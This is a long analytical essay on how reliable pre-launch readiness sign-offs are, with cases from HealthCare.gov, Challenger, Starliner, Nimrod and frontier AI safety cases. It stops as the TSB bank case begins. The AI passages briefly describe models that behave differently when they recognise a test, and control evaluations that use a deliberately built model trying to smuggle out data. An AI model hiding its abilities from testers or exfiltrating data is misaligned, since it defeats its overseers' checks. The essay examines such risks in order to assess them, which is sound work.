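# Reliability of pre-launch readiness attestations for safety-critical systems and frontier AI releases

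## What a readiness attestation is and what makes one reliable

A readiness attestation is a statement by an identified person or body, made before launch, that a system meets stated conditions for use. On 27 September 2013 Marilyn Tavenner, head of the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), signed one for the core of HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance. The site opened four days later. Outages began within two hours, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day, according to a case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for the health department that runs CMS.

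Someone attests that the system is ready before a spacecraft flies, a public IT system opens or a company releases an AI model. The practice exists because the people who decide on a launch can rarely check the system themselves. They must judge how much to rely on a signed statement, given whatever evidence supports it.

### The parts of an attestation

For ordinary products, such as coffee pots and water pipes, the field that deals with attestations is called conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its steps: requirements, evidence, a decision on whether the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements, the attestation, and surveillance to keep the attestation valid. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021) reduces these steps to the questions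 of how the product should perform, how we know that it does, who says so, and whether it will still do so next week.

It helps to divide a launch attestation slightly more finely, into six parts: the claim, the acceptance criteria, the evidence, the signatory, the decision that the attestation permits, and the conditions under which it lapses. The HealthCare.gov launch had problems with nearly all of these.

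Tavenner signed an Authorization to Operate, the document in which a senior federal official accepts responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk. Security testing supports that claim. Yet the inspector general's report also defines the term as a public declaration that the organisation considers the functionality sufficient, a much wider claim that security testing alone cannot support. The launch failed because of capacity problems and software defects. The login system, which already held a full three-year authorization, jammed first. Two days after signing, Tavenner emailed the US chief technology officer that the website would be ready on 1 October. Strictly speaking, that email was the false clearance, meaning an attestation that a system is ready when it is not. The signed authorization was a narrower claim, though a busy reader could mistake it for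 the broader one.

Acceptance criteria are the conditions a system must meet before it may launch. Sound criteria can still omit something the buyer needs. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants an electrically safe coffee pot and a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. They also prefer criteria about performance (the pipe must hold a given pressure) to criteria about design (the pipe must be copper of a given gauge), because buyers care about performance. A waiver is a recorded decision to launch a system even though it fails a criterion. Tavenner's signature came close to being a waiver. Three days earlier, CMS's chief information security officer had warned that the core system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements.

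The evidence that HealthCare.gov was ready was thin. CBS News reported that officials conceded in the memo of 27 September that they had only partly completed the security assessment and had never tested all the code in a single environment, and that the untested parts could count as a "high risk". CMS also never completed an end-to-end test, which checks the whole service from the user's first step to the final result with all its parts connected, because the parts arrived too late. Evidence also has to match the operational profile, the mix and frequency of situations a system meets in real use. HealthCare.gov had 250,000 simultaneous users on its first day, about five times what CMS had expected. In some industries the developer must bring the evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. How much a run of clean tests can prove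 is partly a statistical question.

A signatory is the person or organisation that makes the attestation, and their signature provides little assurance if they have not seen the evidence. Tavenner acted on a recommendation memo signed by two other officials. Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013) reports that one of them, Henry Chao, said he had not known of the risks, would have mentioned them in the memo if he had, and had not personally drafted much of it. Chao said the drafter was Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer. Fryer told congressional investigators that on 20 September she had recommended refusing the authorization. Her statement comes from a press release by the House Oversight Committee, whose majority opposed the law behind the website, but it is consistent with the inspector general's finding that she raised concerns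 that week.

The same evidence may justify attesting that a system is ready for a small launch but not a large one. Tavenner authorized six months of operation, provided that CMS completed the security testing and installed continuous monitoring, but set no limit on how many people could use the system on the first morning. One health department official later called it crazy to open a first version to the whole country at once.

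The authorization's six-month limit was also its lapse condition. CMS did more security testing in December, and in March 2014 its chief information officer signed an ordinary one-year authorization. An expiry date is a crude condition because systems change before it arrives. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable AI systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that each certification name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, safety configuration and deployment route, and the kinds of change that would require a new evaluation. Switching on a new tool or loosening a filter may be enough to require one. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

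AI developers work with the same six parts under other names. Much of the claim and the evidence appears in the system card, a report the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit what a released model will do or who may use it, such as trained refusals and filters. Testing a model also raises two difficulties that testing a website does not. First, testers who find no dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough to bring it out, an effort known as elicitation. Second, a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently from how it would with customers.

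### Test results, certificates, audits and guarantees

A test result is evidence for an attestation, but Carnahan and Phelps state explicitly that testing does not include one. Somebody still has to decide whether the results are good enough, and for what purpose. HealthCare.gov shows how much can go wrong in that decision. On 26 September, CMS staff ran a limited performance test and found that the site could carry far fewer simultaneous users than planned. A contractor more than doubled the computing capacity in about three days, renting planes to bring in hardware. New tests showed a substantially higher limit, and a technical official told Tavenner that capacity was no longer a critical problem. The improvement in the tests may well have been real, but it did not establish that the site could cope with demand.

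A certificate is an attestation issued by an independent body. *What is certification?* (2021), published by IAF, then the international forum of accreditation bodies, defines certification as "third-party attestation." An attestation made by the supplier is usually called a declaration.

Writers use "audit" less consistently. Carnahan and Phelps class it with testing and inspection, as a way of gathering evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the relevant standards. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use it more narrowly, for a check on outcomes that mostly takes place after deployment and tends to be punitive. They reserve "assurance" for work that also covers how people built the system and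 that continues throughout its life, but acknowledge that other writers call all of this auditing. In each usage, an audit is an activity that may end in an attestation or in a list of faults.

An attestation does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note to the definition used by the IEC, which sets international standards for electrical technology. A buyer who wants compensation if the statement proves wrong needs a contract or statute that provides it. The public often assumes that an attestation is a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" from financial auditing, where many people believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

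### Three kinds of signatory

Standards bodies classify signatories by their relation to the product. NIST generally treats the supplier or manufacturer as the first party, the purchaser or user as the second, and an independent entity as the third. Launches need a slightly different division into the developer, a contractor answering to a client, and an outside body.

A developer that launches its own system, as AI companies do, knows more about the system than anyone else and has the most to gain from a finding that it is ready. The developer's own declaration can still have value. Merkel notes that suppliers' declarations are by far the most common form of conformity assessment for products on the world market. The international standard for these declarations requires the supplier to identify itself, the product, the requirements and the person signing, and to have procedures for re-evaluating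 the declaration when something changes. If the declaration is public, outsiders can check and challenge it.

Contractors vouching for their own work also count as first parties in NIST's terms, but someone else makes the launch decision, and a contractor often sees only its own part of the system. QSSI, the firm that built the login system for HealthCare.gov, said afterwards that it had underestimated the load because it had not known every visitor would have to pass through that system. It could have vouched in good faith for its component and still been wrong about the service. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of treating a sound finding about one part as if it settled the question about the whole.

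A client who then signs, as Tavenner did, is making a second-party attestation. The standard vocabulary has no special term for this, although much can depend on the signature. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces the 2020 wording of the international definition and notes that "declaration" and "certification" have no second-party counterpart.

An outside body has no stake in the deal between supplier and buyer, though Merkel adds that it does have a financial interest in the assessment itself. Writers disagree about how separate it must be. Kim and colleagues define a third party as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this would include colleagues from another department. Brundage and colleagues rule out a company's internal audit staff, however separate they are from the product teams.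 In AI, the outside body is usually an outside evaluator, an organisation that is separate from the developer and tests its model or reviews its safety claims. An embedded evaluator does this work inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. Because outside checks differ greatly in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much readers can rely on an audit.

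### Two error rates

Knowing who signed an attestation, and on what evidence, gives a reader reason to trust or doubt it. Working out how much the signature should change the reader's mind requires two error rates. The false clearance rate is the share of unready systems that the signatory approves. The rate of wrongly withheld approval is the share of ready systems that the signatory turns down.

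Suppose 70% of systems are ready when they reach the signatory, who approves 98% of the ready ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 700 are ready and 686 of those are approved. If the signatory also approves 90% of the 300 unready systems, that adds 270 approvals, for a total of 956. A signature then raises the decision-maker's estimate that a system is ready only from 70% to about 72%. If the signatory instead approves only 10% of the unready systems, the total is 716 approvals and the estimate rises to about 96%.

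This is Bayes' rule. Write p for the share of systems that are ready, a for the approval rate among ready systems and f for the approval rate among unready ones:

P(ready | approved) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·f)

A signature multiplies the odds of readiness by a/f, which is about 1.09 for the lenient signatory and 9.8 for the strict one.

| Approves, of ready systems | Approves, of unready systems | Chance of readiness after approval | Chance of readiness after refusal |
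|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 72% | 32% |
| 98% | 10% | 96% | 5% |
| 50% | 45% | 72% | 68% |

The signatory in the last row refuses more than half of all systems, yet their approval is no better evidence of readiness than the lenient signatory's, because their refusals have almost nothing to do with whether the system is ready. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a signatory is reliable, but a very low one is stronger evidence of unreliability, at least where a fair share of systems arrive unready. If a signatory rarely refuses whether or not the system is ready, f must be close to a, and a signature carries hardly any information.

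When the lenient signatory refuses, however, the chance of readiness drops from 70% to 32%, a far bigger change than their approval could produce, so an objection from someone who almost always agrees deserves a lot of attention.

The chance that an approved system is ready also depends on how many comparable systems are ready. On a troubled project, where that share is perhaps only 30%, even the strict signatory's approval raises the chance to just 81%. The rate of false clearance, which is the share of unready systems that get approved, is easily confused with the share of approved systems that are unready. The lenient signatory has a false clearance rate of 90%, yet only 28% of the systems they approve are unready. Someone who looked only at approved launches would see most of them go well and might conclude that the signatory was doing a decent job.

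Whether a shift in probability should alter the decision depends on the stakes. Let L be the loss from launching an unready system and D the loss from delaying a ready one, and ignore all other losses. Launching is the better choice when the chance of readiness exceeds L/(L + D). If a bad launch is ten times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is 91%, and only the strict signatory's approval raises the chance of readiness above it. If a bad launch is only twice as bad, the threshold is 67%, and the decision-maker should launch even without a signature. The lenient signatory's approval does not change the decision in either case.

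HealthCare.gov was close to the limiting case of this model, in which refusal is not possible, a and f are both 100%, and approval leaves the odds unchanged. The inspector general found no sign that CMS's leaders had seriously discussed moving the launch date, and one official recalled that whether to go forward was never in question. The terms of the approval were more informative. The chief information officer normally signs such authorizations, which run for one to three years. This one ran for six months, and CMS had sent it up to the Administrator because of the missing tests. Anyone who knew the usual practice could have learned more from those differences than from the signature.

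### Why inquiries cannot supply the rates

Most of what the public knows about readiness attestations comes from government inquiries into failures. Governments rarely commission long reports on websites that opened on time and worked, or on launches that an official quietly stopped.

In the example above, the lenient signatory produces 270 false clearances per 1,000 systems and the strict one produces 30. Either number is enough to generate many inquiry reports, and the reports might read much alike, with ignored warnings, missing tests and a confident signature. Nobody could tell from the reports alone which signatory had approved the systems. They would also need to know how many unready systems the signatory refused and how many ready ones went through without incident.

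The same gap affects the warning signs that inquiries find. CMS received 18 documented warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013. One official recalled a sense at the time that major projects are always like this, and it is hard to say how wrong that was without a count of the warnings on projects that went well. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to warn against self-certification, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard to warn against auditors who depend on a few large clients. These cases show how such arrangements can fail disastrously, but not how often they do. Merkel observes that suppliers vouch for most of the world's products, which suggests that there are very many uneventful cases.

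Case studies are therefore good evidence of how attestations fail but poor evidence of how often they do. Estimating either error rate requires a full list of the systems that came up for signature, including those nobody wrote a report about, and some way to determine which were actually ready.

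## How reviews and written safety arguments turn evidence into approval

Nobody who signs off on a spacecraft has examined all of it, so the signatory relies on a procedure that turns other people's knowledge into a yes or a no. American spaceflight uses a series of meetings called the flight readiness review. British military aviation uses a document called the safety case, as do the railway and nuclear industries. Both procedures have produced false clearances that led to deaths. In two of the best-documented cases, the space shuttle Challenger and a Royal Air Force Nimrod, someone had described the fatal weakness in writing before anyone signed.

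### The flight readiness review

The review starts with the people who built the hardware and ends with those who decide on the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, described this process for the shuttle. Each contractor certified in writing that its part was ready to fly. NASA's project managers received these certificates, then endorsed their parts to the shuttle's programme manager, confirming that manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout were complete. About two weeks before launch, NASA's head of spaceflight chaired the final review, together with the chief engineer, the directors of the space centres and senior people from the contractors. A mission management team took over for the last 48 hours and met the day before launch to resolve open issues and hear about new problems.

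The contractor at the bottom of this chain vouches for a piece of hardware, but the head of spaceflight at the top can do little more than attest that everyone below has signed. That final signature is therefore useful evidence only if bad news reaches the top as easily as good news does.

On the space shuttle, waivers kept a known hazard from reaching senior managers. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the solid rocket boosters against hot gas. From December 1982 NASA classed these seals as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no back-up and their failure could destroy the shuttle. Damage to one booster later showed that a primary seal had failed and gas had eroded the one behind it. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived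 it for six flights in a row. Neither the head of spaceflight nor the programme manager knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the Commission found no system that required anyone to report them to that level.

Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the seals and that the review records would show this. But the problem was not in the records for Challenger's last flight. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, later found that he had heard so little partly because the booster project had not classed seal erosion as an anomaly, and only anomalies went to his office for formal closure.

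By custom, the contractor had to defend its claim that the hardware was ready, and NASA's engineers tried to find flaws in that claim. This practice protected the process even when the paperwork did not.

### Challenger

Challenger's paperwork was in order. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at the contractor Morton Thiokol, signed the company's certificate for the flight on 9 January 1986, and the final review took place on 15 January. On 27 January, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned of the cold forecast, which was about 26°F (−3°C) for launch time. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), a year before, and that flight had the worst leak of soot past a primary seal. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared cold rubber to a brick, explaining that it hardens and no longer fills gaps well.

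That evening Thiokol put its case to NASA by teleconference. Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, and Kilminster backed him. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later said his point was that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April.

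NASA's side argued that temperature looked like a poor explanation because a booster launched at 75°F had also let soot past a seal. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot, and that it was blacker. But when someone on the call asked him to quantify the danger, he could not, though he had been trying to get the data since October.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching, then gave up. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that the primary seal could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary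 seal would hold if the primary failed. Kilminster read their rationale to NASA from a handwritten page, then signed the recommendation and faxed it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

While the managers conferred, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy over what the acceptance criteria meant. McDonald understood that the boosters had qualified for use between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called that reading asinine, because that much propellant would barely cool even after hours at 100 below zero. If Mulloy was right about the wording, the launch met a criterion that had nothing to do with the seals.

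Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Lund remembered it the same way: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved it. Five of the joints held on the day, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, remarked at the hearing, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

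Evidence before a launch is usually inconclusive, so the side that carries the burden of proof usually loses. Suppose that losing a shuttle and its crew is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. NASA should then launch only if it is more than 99% confident that the shuttle is ready, using the threshold L/(L + D) from the previous section. A 5% chance of disaster is therefore enough reason to wait. But Thiokol's managers had slipped into requiring proof that the launch was unsafe. Under that rule, even a 50% chance of disaster would not have stopped the launch, because it falls well short of proof.

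The reversal also removed the most informative evidence of the night, Thiokol's objection. Thiokol had always certified its boosters in the end, so an objection should have counted for far more than another approval, but only the approval was passed up the chain. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching. He testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the cold would not matter. Mulloy had telephoned Aldrich around midnight about rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, but had not mentioned the argument he had just had. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

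### How an exception becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that Mulloy's six waivers were not reckless. She found the same sequence repeatedly in NASA's records. After a flight came back with damaged seals, engineers formally acknowledged the new risk, studied it, found reasons to think that the joint had margin to spare, and recorded the risk as acceptable. Then the shuttle flew again. Each time, the group compared the latest damage with damage it had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed for no erosion. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

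Vaughan and the Commission agree on most of the facts. In the Commission's summary, NASA and Thiokol at first did not see that the joint was faulty, later left it unrepaired, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying. The Los Angeles Times (1986) quoted the Commission's complaint about "unrelenting pressure" from an accelerating flight schedule. They differ on whether people broke the rules. The Commission thought the waivers had come at the expense of safety. Vaughan thought Mulloy was following procedure, since a waiver is the approved way to record a reasoned exception. Boisjoly's testimony gives her some support. He had himself presented the rationale for continuing to fly with eroding seals, and he was comfortable with it as long as conditions stayed within past experience.

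The disagreement affects how a review should be designed. If secrecy was the problem, sending every waiver to senior managers would largely fix it. If Vaughan is right, senior managers would have received six well-argued waivers and quite possibly accepted them all, so the review would also have needed someone from outside the group who still compared the seals with the original criterion.

Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report gives a reason to think that senior managers would have accepted them. When he asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle, working engineers said roughly 1 in 100 and managers said about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22% using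 the engineers' figure and 0.025% using the managers'. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights.

People who start with such different risk estimates will interpret the same warning differently. If a warning sign is 100 times more likely before a fatal flight than before a safe one, Bayes' rule raises the engineers' estimate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2, and the managers' from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The managers' new estimate still seems low enough to approve the flight.

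Feynman also rejected the "safety factor of three" that Thiokol's managers had relied on. NASA's managers had been claiming this factor for the seals because the erosion went only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman compared this to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, he wrote, but it has no safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack.

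### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time on 5 June 2024. As Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams approached the International Space Station, five thrusters shut down and the capsule could no longer move forward. The crew and mission control restored four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA (2026) has since classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and released its investigators' report.

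Much of that report, as quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, resembles what the Rogers Commission found. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. Tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might run hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, who now heads NASA, said that earlier investigations had often stopped short of the cause, applied a fix or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly.

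SpaceQ (2026) lists a second gap. NASA required Starliner to be able to leave orbit even after two failures in its propulsion system. The design had not met this plain acceptance criterion since early development, but despite years of reviews, nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch.

The investigators blamed part of the problem on the contract. NASA was buying flights as a service and had limited involvement in the design, so it never gathered enough data and knowledge to accept the capsule properly. They also blamed weak systems engineering at Boeing and the priority NASA's programme gave to having two companies fly astronauts, which led it to take on extra risk.

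The burden of proof came up again once the capsule was in orbit and NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should ride it home. Some of the people interviewed felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which observed those meetings from outside, came to nearly the opposite view in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), praising NASA for presuming risk and demanding proof of safety. Perhaps the panel was judging the final decision, while the interviewees were describing the weeks of shouting that came before it. NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home on Starliner, which returned empty in September 2024. They returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

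The empty Starliner landed safely, but that is weak evidence that NASA had mistakenly turned down a ready system, just as 24 safe shuttle flights were weak evidence that the O-rings were sound. Another Starliner thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control that axis. The investigators wrote that losing that one too would have meant losing a crew.

### What a safety case contains

A review meeting produces signatures and charts but sometimes leaves little record of the reasoning. A safety case puts the reasoning in writing, so that someone who was not at the meeting can look for weak steps. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claims.

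Take a passenger lift in an office block. The top claim is that the lift is acceptably safe for up to eight people. The argument is that the engineers looked for every way the lift could kill somebody, found two, and dealt with both. That leaves two smaller claims to support:

- The car cannot move while its doors are open. Testers tried to start it 1,000 times with the doors open, and the motor never ran.
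- The car cannot fall. Testers released a fully loaded car, and the emergency brake stopped it.

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and the evidence at the ends of the branches. They usually use Goal Structuring Notation.

The lift can still kill someone even if both sets of tests are sound. The top claim also depends on the engineers having found every serious hazard, and on nothing defeating both protections at once. Suppose a power cut strands the car and a caretaker releases the brake by hand to lower it. The car then moves with its doors open while the motor is off. All 1,000 tests were accurate, but they covered only the motor. A reader who sees the whole argument has a fair chance of spotting this gap, but one who sees only two successful test reports probably does not.

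### Nimrod

A written safety argument does not help if nobody reads it. On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most likely escaped during air-to-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The design flaws behind this dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished in 2005, that was meant to find this kind of danger.

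The government published the inquiry's findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two of the Nimrod safety case's three phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the hazard that destroyed XV230 was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company in effect vouched that the work was complete and gave the impression that its customer could sign. According to Haddon-Cave, it deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards were still open.

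QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as the independent adviser, signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of its reports, and sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting. Its approval therefore did not provide the outside check it should have. The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully. It accepted the work, took over the remaining hazards and rated the one that proved fatal "Tolerable".

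To a senior official, this would have looked like three organisations vouching for one aircraft. But QinetiQ's signature was no evidence of readiness. An adviser who has not read a report approves a bad one as readily as a good one, so in terms of the error rates in the previous section, f equals a and the odds of readiness stay the same. The project team was relying on the same reports. The only signature with any substance came from a company that knew the work was unfinished.

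A 2007 UK government procedure for defence safety cases distinguishes three things a signature can mean. A signatory who agrees a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. One who endorses it asserts that it meets policy and good practice, and one who authorises it accepts responsibility. It is hard to see how QinetiQ could honestly have signed even in the first sense.

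BAE Systems responded, in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected, that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British and American accident investigators confirmed the main conclusions of the original military inquiry. The hazards were open regardless of what started the fire.

Haddon-Cave blamed much of the carelessness on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will treat its safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it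 existed.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

The Nimrod's safety case failed largely because people neglected or hid things. Careful and honest authors can also reason badly. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found eight public safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each one and marked the reasoning they thought faulty, then agreed on a joint list.

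Reviewers found 29 fallacies in a safety case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all European airspace, and only 2 in a safety case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

Most of the faults in the first case involved evidence that did not bear on the claim. The case offered four statements to show that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The airspace study argued from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole, and did not consider what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to another across a boundary. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. It is close to the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues describe.

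The two reviewers agreed on little. In the first case, one marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, but judging by their totals, only four were on both lists. Part of the gap arose because one reviewer stopped marking a repeated fault after the first few instances. But each reviewer also found two passages of misleading language, and none of these were the same. Since two attentive readers can overlap so little, it is not very reassuring when a single reviewer finds no flaws.

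These counts don't establish a general error rate, because Greenwell and colleagues chose the cases for readability and two of the three were preliminary. They also judged the arguments, not the systems, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

They went on to compile a checklist of 33 fallacies in eight groups, from circular reasoning to the omission of key evidence. They left out deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain it, and wishful thinking because they thought it unlikely to appear explicitly. The Nimrod case casts some doubt on both assumptions. A reviewer using the checklist might well have caught QinetiQ's and the project team's bad reasoning if they had written any of it down, but could not have learned from it that BAE Systems was keeping quiet about its open hazards.

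### Whether the format invites confirmation

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the task itself is a problem, even for careful authors. People asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. In hazard analysis, people do the opposite, starting from an accident and working backwards to find out how the system could cause it.

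Haddon-Cave had come to a similar view of military safety cases. He thought they were used to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been used to examine why it might not be, and he called the results "self-fulfilling". He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases".

Someone should try hard to show that the system will fail, but they should not have to prove it to stop the launch. If the attempt leaves doubt, the launch should wait. The problem with Challenger was that engineers had to prove the launch unsafe.

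Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write and check them. Haddon-Cave, one of these defenders, calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended keeping them, provided that they became shorter, that the services wrote them in-house and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft had a major part in the work. According to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator set up after his review, ministers accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected his proposal to rename safety cases. The regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, now warns authors about the mistakes made in the Nimrod safety case.

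Other defenders have tried to include the doubts in the document. In their Assurance 2.0 approach, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask writers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and then to answer each one or leave it visible in the document. In the lift example, a defeater for the first claim would be that the car might move without its motor.

I think that in most such cases, defeaters answer much of Leveson's objection only if someone other than the author supplies some of them.

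An author who already believes the system is safe will tend to think of doubts that are easy to answer. Outside readers also have to examine the argument itself. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Neither supporters nor critics of safety cases have much evidence on whether similar systems have fewer accidents when their developers must write one, which is the question that would settle their dispute.

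### Safety cases for AI

Researchers began adapting safety cases to advanced AI in earnest in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers.

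Inability is the simplest of these to argue. Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for it in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker and chooses test tasks to represent each one. If the model fails tasks that are easier than a real attack, it should also fail at the real attack.

An inability argument has the same weak step as the lift argument, because its list of attacks may be incomplete. The tasks may not be easier than the attacks, and weak elicitation or evaluation awareness may have hidden what the model can do. The argument also expires, because a better model may pass the tests that the last one failed.

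The developer then has to base its argument on safeguards or control. In an example from Clymer and colleagues (2025), testers measure how much effort it takes to get past safeguards against misuse, and the developer uses the result to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk. Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety argument for a model that might work against its developer. One team deliberately builds a model that tries to smuggle out data, and the developer checks whether its control measures stop it. Some developers now publish risk reports that make similar arguments.

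The top claim in such a case is usually stated without qualification, for instance that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Nobody can be certain of that, so whoever decides on the release needs to know how confident the case's authors are. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a cyber inability argument and found confidence hard to quantify, although trying to do so helped improve the argument. For the claims at the bottom of the argument tree, they proposed having language models play a panel of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, though they can still be wrong.

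The difficulty is older than AI. Holloway and Johnson, in *Reducing Our Ignorance*, treated software safety as mainly a matter of what people know and how confident they can be in it. They had earlier listed 21 basic questions of this kind and discussed why engineers struggle to answer them adequately.

Suppose that an argument has five steps, that the conclusion needs all of them, and that the developer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, it is 95%. In the worst case, where no two steps are ever wrong together, it is 75%. If a bad launch would do ten times as much harm as a needless delay, the decision-maker needs to be about 91% confident to approve the release. The same five estimates can therefore justify a release or rule it out, depending on how the doubts are related,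 which a tree of claims does not normally record. All three figures also assume that the five steps cover everything that could go wrong. In the lift example, they would have had to include the caretaker.

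## How contractors' confirmations reach the people who decide

Thiokol built one part of the space shuttle, and its engineers' objection had to pass through only a few levels of management. A large bank or government website depends on dozens of suppliers, most of whom never meet the people who decide on the launch. Their confirmations go to a main contractor, then to a senior manager, and finally into a summary for a board or a minister. Regulators have documented this process in unusual detail for TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018.

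### TSB's new platform

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, Sabis, was to build and then run that version.

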